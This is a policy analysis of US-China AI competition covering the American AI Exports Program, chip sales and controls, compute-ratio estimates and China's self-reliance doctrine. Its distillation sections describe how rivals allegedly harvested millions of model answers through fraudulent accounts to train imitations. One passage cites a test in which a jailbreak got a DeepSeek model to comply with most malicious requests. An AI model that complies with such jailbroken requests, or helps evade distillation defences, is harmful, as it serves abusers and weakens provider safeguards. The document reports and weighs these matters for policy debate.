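Washington's main tool for selling the whole stack is the American AI Exports Program. Companies apply in consortia, each led by an American "anchor" company. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a consortium must cover five layers but doesn't need a buyer. The ownership rules vary by layer and refer to "countries of concern", which include China.

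| Layer | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51% American content by value normally qualifies |
| 2. Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51% American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
| 4. Security | Protection for models and systems | No supplier from a country of concern |
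| 5. Applications | Software for sectors such as health, farming or defence | No supplier from a country of concern |

The American AI Exports Program excludes nearly all Chinese technology, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). The hardware rule is more flexible. Applicants must disclose any products from countries of concern, which implies that officials might accept some, and a package with less than 51% American content can still succeed. That flexibility may be necessary because American chip designers rely on TSMC.

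The rules also allow a foreign company, in exceptional cases, to supply the models or most of the hardware in a package for its home country. A French company, for example, could provide the model in a package for France. That would make France less dependent at one layer of the stack, which might make the package easier to sell.

Companies submitted 78 applications before the window closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, and several lead more than one, according to The Free Press Journal. The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, so the announcement came roughly two months after the last decisions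 were due.

American diplomats and trade officials will present the 33 packages to foreign buyers as a menu. They can introduce a consortium to foreign governments, argue for its bid and refer it to federal lenders. The consortium also gets priority in export licensing. *U.S. Asks For Input To Shape Global AI Strategy* (Stinebower, 2025) explains that the order allows for loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. Finance could come from ExportAI, an initiative that the US Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But the department does not guarantee any consortium a licence, a loan or a buyer.

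The America First Policy Institute worries that the programme will be short of money. The Export-Import Bank could still lend about $100 billion as of September 2025, but its chair planned to use that money for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. The institute wants the government to reserve for the programme up to a quarter of the lending and investment limits of the bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, another federal agency. That would provide about $75 billion, which is still small compared with what American technology companies are spending on their own data centres.

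The Commerce Department set 30 November 2026 as the opening date of a second route for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a particular foreign deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. A government that already has data centres could therefore buy American security software and models without replacing its hardware.

It is unclear whether any of the 33 consortia has sold a package abroad yet, though two weeks after selection would have been very early for a sale. The largest recent deals appear to have been made outside the programme. The US Department of Commerce announced the Qatar agreement a week after the selections without mentioning the programme. The agreement allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, including up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Nvidia's partners also plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel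 by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In 2025 Washington authorised no more than 35,000 chips each for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The split in the Qatar deal affects how much dependence it creates. If relations soured, Qatar's national AI company would keep its share of up to 100,000 chips, but American firms could stop customers using the other 200,000.

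### Would these sales happen anyway?

In June 2026, before the department made its selections, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft and warned against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

If a rich Gulf state already wants Nvidia chips and has the cash, federal help changes little. A loan could matter much more to a poorer government that is considering a cheap Huawei system. The selected packages give some grounds for concern that federal help will go where it changes little. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that one consortium belongs to the American software company Salesforce, which says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Salesforce may well find new customers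 through the programme, but it could already find them without it.

The department's rules partly address this by favoring proposals that target markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But officials don't rank proposals against one another. They approve every one they judge to be in the national interest, so this preference may do little to steer help to the contested markets.

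There is also some evidence that export finance creates new sales. The America First Policy Institute cites research finding that each dollar of Export-Import Bank investment causes $4.50 of additional American exports. This finding covers exports in general, and AI may be different because buyers have been queuing for the best chips. The institute itself doubts that the programme's incentives are large enough to attract the biggest American AI firms, which would mean that the companies with the most to sell need the programme least.

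### Would it work on China?

Rhodium Group objects to using this plan on China. Its analysts think keeping China dependent on American technology was arguably viable before the October 2022 chip controls. Since then, Beijing has treated reliance on its chief adversary as a national security danger. Chinese developers may prefer Nvidia's chips, but they have seen Washington change the rules and have good reason to prepare for it to do so again.

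Huawei is reportedly working on translation software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its own Ascend chips. It took a similar approach with its phone system, HarmonyOS, which at first ran apps made for Google's Android, giving developers time to write new versions. In 2024 Huawei prepared a release that no longer depended on Android. The chip problem is harder, as Rhodium Group acknowledges, but the Chinese government, Huawei and many Chinese developers all want it solved.

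The policy may also reward the progress it is meant to discourage. The Biden administration set a limit on the chips China could buy and tightened it over time. Under what Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", Washington would instead allow better American chips into China as Chinese ones improve, so that Nvidia could always compete. By supporting Huawei, Beijing would then get both a better domestic chip and American permission to buy a better foreign one.

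Selling an American chip hurts Huawei only if the buyer would otherwise have bought from Huawei. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more, while Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell chips by July. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, extra American chips add to China's total compute and take little business from Huawei. Rhodium Group notes that chips like the H20 suit inference (running finished models), so they would help China spread AI through its factories.

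Defenders of selling can reply that even temporary dependence can be useful. Every year that Chinese developers stay with CUDA brings revenue to Nvidia and gives Huawei fewer users to test its software. Rhodium Group accepts that Nvidia would have no trouble finding buyers in the near term, and that Chinese leaders worry that pushing their AI companies too hard towards domestic chips would slow them down. Defenders can therefore argue that delaying the switch to domestic chips by several years would justify the policy, especially if those years decide the AI race.

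They can also point out that Washington need not sell China everything. Rhodium Group expects the administration to keep its controls on the machines that make advanced chips, and these controls limit Huawei's output. This is probably the strongest defence of selling to China, since a customer that can't make its own chips has few alternatives. It also makes the seller's intentions obvious to Beijing, because Washington offers the chips but withholds the means of making them.

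### The dependence that advocates of sharing must disown

Advocates of sharing need the rival to believe that the leader won't use the arrangement against it. For advocates of selling, the purpose is to make leaving difficult. The same shipment of chips could serve either plan, but the plans would lead to different choices about software. A leader that wanted to show good faith would help customers move their code between suppliers, and might even welcome Huawei's translation software, while one that wanted lock-in would try to prevent this.

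The two plans are hard to pursue at once. Chinese officials can read what Lutnick said about addiction and weigh it when another American official offers them a share of AI's gains. Open talk of making customers dependent lowers China's trust, so a later promise would have to be more generous or better guaranteed.

Americans react much the same way when they are the dependent party. In September 2025, Washington extended its chip controls to foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. Ten days later, Beijing threatened controls on products anywhere that contained Chinese rare earths, and Washington suspended its rule for a year. The America First Policy Institute concludes that the United States must escape its reliance on Chinese minerals, and a Chinese planner could make the same argument for replacing CUDA.

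## The case for withholding: distillation and the compute lead

Advocates of withholding think that sharing American AI with China or selling it there arms a rival. The chips that train a chatbot can also train a system that finds security holes in a power grid's software, and a customer with extensive access to a strong model can use its answers to train a weaker one to imitate it. These advocates want Washington to keep advanced chips, rented compute and the best models away from Chinese developers for as long as it can.

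Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two versions of the year 2028, when the company expects AI to be able to transform whole economies. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead growing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing has adopted them faster across its economy, army and hacking units. Anthropic worries especially about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. The company also thinks a close race would tempt firms on both sides to skimp on testing.

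Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back, so its advice deserves the same caution as Nvidia's advice to sell. Anthropic does not oppose selling to other countries. Its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) that the full American stack should spread around the world but should not power China's. He also seemed to answer Lutnick's remark about addiction, arguing that the only addiction Beijing will tolerate is other countries' addiction to Chinese technology.

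Anthropic applies the same principle to its own customers. It already refused to serve China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by owners based in restricted regions. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent lost access even if all its staff worked in Singapore. Chhabra said no other leading AI company had gone as far. But the rule can't stop customers who lie about their identity, and much of the dispute in 2026 was about customers who allegedly lied.

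### How distillation works

Distillation needs a strong model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. A developer collects many questions, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. Where possible it also stores the teacher's reasoning, because the written steps show how to approach a problem and a bare answer doesn't. The developer throws out the poor answers and trains the student on the rest, adjusting its parameters until it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. For questions x and teacher answers y, training reduces the quantity

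−Σ log p(y | x),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill, and its developer avoids much of the expensive trial and error that produced that skill.

Distillation can use a small data set. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this project and several like it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

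AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's capabilities even through a monitored API, by training its own model on the answers. Honest customers request the same kinds of answers, so a single question rarely reveals how the sender will use the reply. A provider may eventually notice a suspicious pattern across many accounts and cut them off, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

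Distillation also has limits. The student must start from a capable base model, which takes a great deal of compute to build. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who distinguishes pretraining, the huge run that gives a model its basic abilities, from post-training, which refines particular skills. Distillation mostly helps with post-training. The developer also needs chips to serve its customers after training. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

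Distillation may also pass on a model's skills without its safeguards, and Anthropic argues that this is likely when the distillation is illicit. As evidence that Chinese models are less guarded, *2028* cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. The test shows a large difference in safety, but not that distillation caused it, since a company can also neglect safety in a model it built alone.

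### The accusations of 2026

American companies made the first detailed claims. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that most of the hostile distillation it had seen appeared to come from China. The White House science office then published a memo on the practice. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing.

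The numbers grew through the year. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's later counts for individual companies, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a claim OpenAI made on 30 September.

| Accuser | Companies named | Scale claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
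| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | Billions of tokens (word fragments) since late 2024 |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot | Related activity by more than 15,000 users |
| Anthropic, autumn | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | Alibaba alone: over 151 million exchanges in May to July |

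Alibaba's alleged total of exchanges with Claude is about 30,000 times the number of answers in the Shanghai project. But the total doesn't show how many exchanges became training data, and Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The company figures come from the companies' own records, and the House committee largely repeated them. The security agencies may have their own intelligence, but they work for a government that is in a trade dispute with Beijing. A later report claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK notes that the report came from anonymous sources and that no independent party has published server logs or training data to support it. The Reuters documents are better evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, because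 Chinese researchers wrote many of them. But they describe work the researchers were willing to publish, which falls well short of proving a covert campaign.

Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design. At a July meeting with their American counterparts in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and listings on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, and the state-run China Daily responded with *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that Beijing was threatening "countermeasures"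 by September. Washington had not blacklisted anyone for distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

The law may explain part of the hesitation. Distillation itself is legal, and the accusations mainly concern breaches of the providers' terms of service. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal.

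### How much distillation helps

Accounts differ on how much distillation helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason, and the security agencies call it the core of the accused companies' strategy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

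Chan (2026) was similarly sceptical before the House committee in April. He called the distillation campaigns serious and wanted companies to prevent them, but said that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent". Chinese laboratories have published new methods that American researchers recognise as real advances, such as DeepSeek's way of cutting the memory and computation a model needs to handle long texts. Some of these methods look like responses to a shortage of chips, since a company with unlimited chips has less reason to invent them.

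Published Chinese research shows that distillation works for particular tasks. Alibaba researchers used OpenAI models in 2025 to make training material in languages other than Chinese. A 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan describes using an OpenAI model to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming tasks. These projects don't show how far behind Chinese models would be without distilling American ones.

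A better test began in the autumn, when Anthropic tightened its defences. It claimed early signs that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* adds that the company gave up significant revenue from distillers who were paying customers, and that it expects a permanent contest with distillers. If distillation matters as much as Washington believes, Chinese releases should have slowed after the defences were tightened.

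Better safeguards against distillation may have slowed at least one Chinese developer. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, and that one source blamed the delay partly on these safeguards. Zhipu did release GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing and much smaller model. That is slightly at odds with Chan's expectation that safeguards would affect such in-between releases first, although one company's schedule is weak evidence. Anonymous insiders may also prefer to blame Washington for delays they caused themselves.

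The defences work only if every strong provider adopts them. Sources in the Astra report said that the Chinese laboratories turned to OpenAI after Anthropic's models became harder to probe. A company that refuses these customers loses revenue, which may go to a competitor with looser checks.

### How large the compute lead is

Advocates of withholding would worry about chips even without distillation. Developers need compute to train models, serve customers and run the experiments that lead to better training methods, so Anthropic expects a lead in compute to grow into a lead in ideas. Chhabra called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. China has plenty of engineers and electricity. *2028* quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really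 huge". Customers who want these chips have a reason to exaggerate their effect, but Beijing would prefer to hear that domestic chips are good enough.

The estimates of the lead measure different things:

| What is compared | Advantage of the United States or its partners | Where the estimate appears |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute | 9 to 12 times | AI Frontiers |
| Nvidia's yearly output against Huawei's | 25 times in 2026, 50 times in 2027 | Anthropic |
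| Capacity to make advanced logic chips, adjusted for quality | 35 to 38 times | House committee |
| The same, after subtracting defective chips | 170 to 180 times | House committee |
| Output of high-bandwidth memory | About 3,090 times in 2025, 70 times in 2026 | House committee |

The first row comes from AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary on an AI policy site. It counts every chip in use, including the Nvidia chips that China has bought or smuggled, while the other rows count what factories can make. China's position therefore looks far worse if foreign supplies stop. The committee's figures, taken from the Institute for Progress, include production by partners such as Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch AI's count by location gives a ratio of nearly five to one, but it comes from an incomplete sample and isn't directly comparable.

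Nobody knows China's chip output with much confidence. For 2025, the Trump administration put Huawei's output at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. For 2026, Chan cites plans for 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and 500,000 from its Chinese competitor Cambricon. The Institute for Progress expects China to make only enough high-bandwidth memory for 275,000 of Huawei's previous model. The plans are compatible with that forecast only if the chipmakers use stockpiled or foreign memory, or need less of it per chip.

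### How far chip sales would narrow it

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering licences to sell China the Nvidia H200, an older chip that still has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C. Chinese customers may buy up to half as many H200s as American customers, which could mean 2 million chips, according to AI Frontiers.

The table gives a rough estimate of the effect of H200 sales to China. Stanford HAI's world total and Epoch AI's ownership shares imply that the five big American firms hold about 12 million H100 equivalents. At a ratio of ten to one, China has about 1.2 million. An H200 does roughly as many calculations per second as an H100, so each one sold adds about one H100 equivalent to China's total. Purely for illustration, the figures in the last column are based on American holdings doubling during the period of the sales while China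 adds 0.6 million from other sources.

| H200s sold to China | American advantage at today's holdings | American advantage after a year of growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 400,000 | 7.5 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 1 million | 5.5 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 million | 3.8 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

Large sales could more than double China's compute, but the American lead would still be substantial. The House committee says that each H200 also uses scarce memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into chips for American buyers. If every chip sold to China meant one fewer for American buyers, the bottom-right figure would fall from about 6.3 to 5.8, a small change compared with the effect of the sale itself.

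AI Frontiers proposes a compromise between selling and withholding. Washington would permit only chips that match the best ones China already makes in commercial quantities, so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei without giving China the benefit of America's faster progress. It would also cap the number of chips to keep total American compute at perhaps eight or nine times China's. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, wants a stricter rule that would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one. In the illustration above, Moolenaar's rule would allow 400,000 chips after a year of growth but not a million.

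Both rules depend on a measurement that experts disagree on. An official who believes the low estimate of Huawei's output will calculate a larger American lead, and approve more sales, than one who believes the high estimate. AI Frontiers points out that chips last for years, so any sold by mistake would stay in use after the policy was corrected. It advises officials to decide which error would be worse and to risk the other one instead. Rhodium Group's objection to a "sliding scale" also applies to tying the quality of chips sold to that of Chinese chips, though the cap on numbers would limit Beijing's reward.

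### Does withholding keep a lead, and for how long?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but China is still close behind in AI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. Chhabra responds to such evidence by asking where China would be without the controls. That is a fair question, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

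A simple model at least shows what the compute lead ought to be worth. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows g times a year, and each country's largest training run is proportional to its total compute. A country with 1/R of the leader's compute then lags by

ln R / ln g years.

If compute grows fivefold a year and the leader has 10 times as much as its rival, the rival lags by about 17 months. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months would require a ratio between 5 and 25, so it is plausible on these assumptions. Selling 2 million H200s would cut the ratio after a year of growth from 13 to 6, and the lead from 19 months to about 14.

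The actual lag of six or seven months fits a ratio of only about 2.4. Advocates of withholding attribute the difference to distillation, smuggling and rented compute abroad, and expect the lead to grow once the US government closes these channels. Sceptics can reply that compute matters less than the model assumes. China may also concentrate its chips on a few large training runs while American firms use more of theirs to serve customers.

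The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. Chinese firms are now finding it harder to rent compute because of the November rule, though VOA reports that some data centres have until 17 February to obtain permission to continue. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could double from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that the effect would vary, since Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other developers do. Tom's Hardware says the overall gap could reach nine months. If the overall gap grows past a year, the case for withholding becomes much stronger. If it stays near six months with both channels mostly shut, guarding compute so closely was probably a mistake.

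Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the longer run. An advocate who expects transformative AI by 2028 can accept that tradeoff, because a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s would come too late to matter. If the transition is slower, the United States would gain a few years of lead but then face a rival that no longer needs American suppliers.

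Withholding also affects how the rival sees its future. Anthropic believes a large lead would help with safety talks, since the United States could bargain from strength and its companies could be more careful. Lowering China's chance of winning does make racing less attractive. But *2028* openly discusses locking in a lead during a short window and lists no benefit to China for accepting second place. A government that fears permanent inferiority will see that fear confirmed and learn the date by which it would have to act.

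## The case for refusing: China's self-reliance doctrine

China's government gives much the same answer to Americans who want to sell it AI technology and to those who want to withhold it. It says China should learn to make the technology itself, because the United States can cut off its supply at any time. Xi Jinping has told Chinese scientists that a country cannot get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them.

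On this view, a ban is better than a generous offer in one respect, because it pushes Chinese companies to buy from one another, which gives domestic suppliers money and experience. An advocate of refusal can agree with Lutnick that American chips are addictive and, for that reason, want China to buy fewer of them.

The self-reliance doctrine is older than the American chip controls. Chinese planners began to emphasize the term "core technologies" in 2006. According to *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024), they meant a few fundamental technologies that China had not mastered and could not buy.

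### The list of 35 strangleholds

In 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that relied on American parts. That year *Science and Technology Daily*, a government newspaper, ran a series of articles on 35 technologies that China had to import because it could not make them well enough or in large enough quantities. China's Ministry of Education later summarised the series, calling these "stranglehold" technologies.

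The newspaper's articles were unusually frank in naming foreign suppliers and speculating about what would happen if they cut China off. Chinese policy papers often contain complaints about dependence on foreigners but rarely specify which technologies or which foreigners, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the worst dependencies were on high-end electronic components and special steel alloys, where one or a few companies in the United States and similar democracies dominated the market.

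Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, are the first entry in CSET's appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*. The leading suppliers are ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan. ASML buys its lenses from the German company Zeiss, so a Chinese rival has to match both ASML's machines and Zeiss's lenses.

The government then organised research around the problem. Its main science funding body launched an emergency project on chokepoints, according to The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese technology. In 2020 Bai Chunli, then head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the academy would turn the American list of chokepoints into research tasks for its institutes. Chen Jin, a scholar whose advice officials often seek, has argued in the party press for joint research on domestic versions of these technologies, the Jamestown Foundation reports.

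Officials use a small set of phrases for all this, and translators render them differently.

| Chinese term | Common translation | What officials mean |
|---|---|---|
| *ka bozi* (卡脖子) | "Stuck neck", stranglehold, chokepoint | A foreigner can strangle a Chinese industry by withholding one product |
| *shouzhi yu ren* (受制于人) | "Controlled by others" | The position of a country that relies on such products |
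| *zili ziqiang* (自立自强) | Self-reliance and self-strengthening | The general remedy |
| *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) | "Independent and controllable" | Technology that China can make and change without foreign permission |
| *xinxing juguo tizhi* (新型举国体制) | "New whole-of-nation system" | The state directs institutes and companies towards a few targets |

### Xi's instructions on AI and the new Five-Year Plan

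On 25 April 2025, Xi chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the senior officials who run the Communist Party. It was their first on the subject since 2018. According to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told the officials to "face disparities head-on". He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software and use them to build an "autonomously controllable" system. That phrase is another translation of *zizhu kekong*.

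*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from the Berlin research institute MERICS, treats this emphasis as a fairly recent turn, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. Xi did mention cooperation at the session, calling AI a potential "international public good" and saying China should help poorer countries build up their technology. He named nothing in that passage that China hoped to receive.

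In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises "unconventional measures" (other translators write "extraordinary measures") to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. A separate list of frontier projects includes high-performance AI chips and the software to run them.

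The planners did not explain what the measures would be. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, a note from the consultancy Trivium China, points to a clue in an article in the Central Party School's journal, published alongside the plan. The article cited American and European chip laws as examples of unconventional legislation, subsidies and local-content rules. The note adds that no document from that legislative session openly ordered a sweeping replacement of foreign products.

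A Five-Year Plan binds officials more than companies. Government bodies must draw up their own arrangements to carry it out, and central funds go first to its main projects, according to *China's AI Policies*, an unfinished draft by Jernite, Chen and colleagues from the AI company Hugging Face and its collaborators. A private developer can still prefer a foreign chip, even when it can see where the subsidies will go.

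### What Beijing expects to spend on compute

On 9 June, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked data centres, most of which state telecoms firms would run. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) noted that officials had already projected that sum in January 2025.

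The official figure is now higher. On 31 July the government's economic planning agency forecast 4 trillion yuan (about $589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Most of this spending will come from companies, so the forecast is not a state budget. A third figure, over 7 trillion yuan for 2026 alone, covers much besides AI, including power grids, communications and public-service facilities, according to MLex's *China plans 7 trillion yuan infrastructure push to support AI economy* (2026).

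Spread evenly, 4 trillion yuan is about $118 billion a year. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony given to Congress in April, put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, and the four companies have since raised them. The comparison is rough because the American companies also build abroad and buy much that has nothing to do with AI. Even so, Beijing is not trying to match American spending.

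Bloomberg's sources also said that at least 80% of the chips in the new network would be Chinese. No official has publicly confirmed that figure. If the final plan keeps that minimum, up to a fifth of the chips could still be foreign.

### How far China has got

Rhodium Group scored each layer of its eight-layer stack from 0 to 4 by market share. It defines "partners" as the other G7 members, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

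| Layer | United States | Its partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Communications networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On its own, the United States scores barely higher than China in semiconductors. US partners supply most of the strength that China has to overcome, and China has no comparable group of allies to fill its gaps.

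Beijing spends most where China is weakest. MERICS finds that state support is heaviest for chips, while the government leaves big technology companies to develop the software used to build models and gives model developers a favourable environment but less direct help.

**Chips.** The state's main chip investment fund, launched in 2014, has raised 139 billion, 204 billion and 340 billion yuan in three rounds. MERICS calls the results mixed. The money helped build SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, but another favoured company, Tsinghua Unigroup, collapsed. Chinese-made chips took about 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to industry figures that Chan cites, whereas Nvidia alone held 90% or more before 2023. Washington had barred Nvidia's best chips from China in the meantime, so the shift is weak evidence of how good the Chinese chips are.

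China's output of AI chips is hard to forecast. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make the processors for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 if few of them work and Huawei's AI chips get a quarter of the advanced production lines. If more of them work and Huawei's AI chips get half the lines, the estimate rises above 6 million. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds data close to the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company control the world market for this memory, and American rules ban its sale to China. Huawei can draw on a stockpile for a while, but will then depend on ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese company that planned to start mass-producing the memory in 2026 and had yet to prove it could.

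Chips made in China also depend on foreign equipment. Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking tools. But over the seven quarters after mid-2024, the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China fell at an annual rate of 3%, while those of the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese toolmakers would match foreign suppliers' sales in China in a little over three years. It will probably take longer, because Chinese companies have advanced fastest in the machines that are easier to make. Chan reports that a Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, but that commercial use is likely to be years away.

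Buying the machines doesn't end the dependence either, because they gradually fail without spare parts and maintenance. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. The doctrine's supporters can cite the bill as strong evidence for self-reliance.

**Software for building models.** Most developers, including those in China, use PyTorch or TensorFlow, which American companies created and made free to copy and change. MERICS thinks Washington probably couldn't cut China off from them. Chinese companies have built alternatives anyway, with limited success. On Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code, a 2025 search for Huawei's MindSpore returned 684 results, against more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Huawei also writes extensions so that PyTorch will run on its chips. CANN,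 Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, is a more serious weakness. MERICS describes frequent crashes and models that need substantial changes before they will run on a newer Huawei chip.

China comes closest to self-reliance in AI models. Its developers built their models partly on foreign research and on Meta's published Llama designs, and they benefited from a home market closed to the leading Western chatbots. But every model that has set a new overall record on Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American, and Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese models trailed by three to fourteen months over that period. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap came mainly from compute. He said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions.

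Huawei's flagship AI system uses 2.5 times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system to do the same computing. Rhodium Group calculates that China will have enough spare electricity by 2030 to match American computing capacity even with the less efficient machines, provided it can make enough chips. Refusing foreign chips is therefore less of a handicap for China than it would be for a country with an overloaded grid.

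### Where officials and companies pull apart

The 2018 articles blamed Chinese buyers as well as foreign governments. According to CSET's summary, they complained that both private and state-owned companies often put their brands and profits ahead of industrial policy, and bought important components from trusted foreign suppliers because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Universities made breakthroughs that nobody turned into products.

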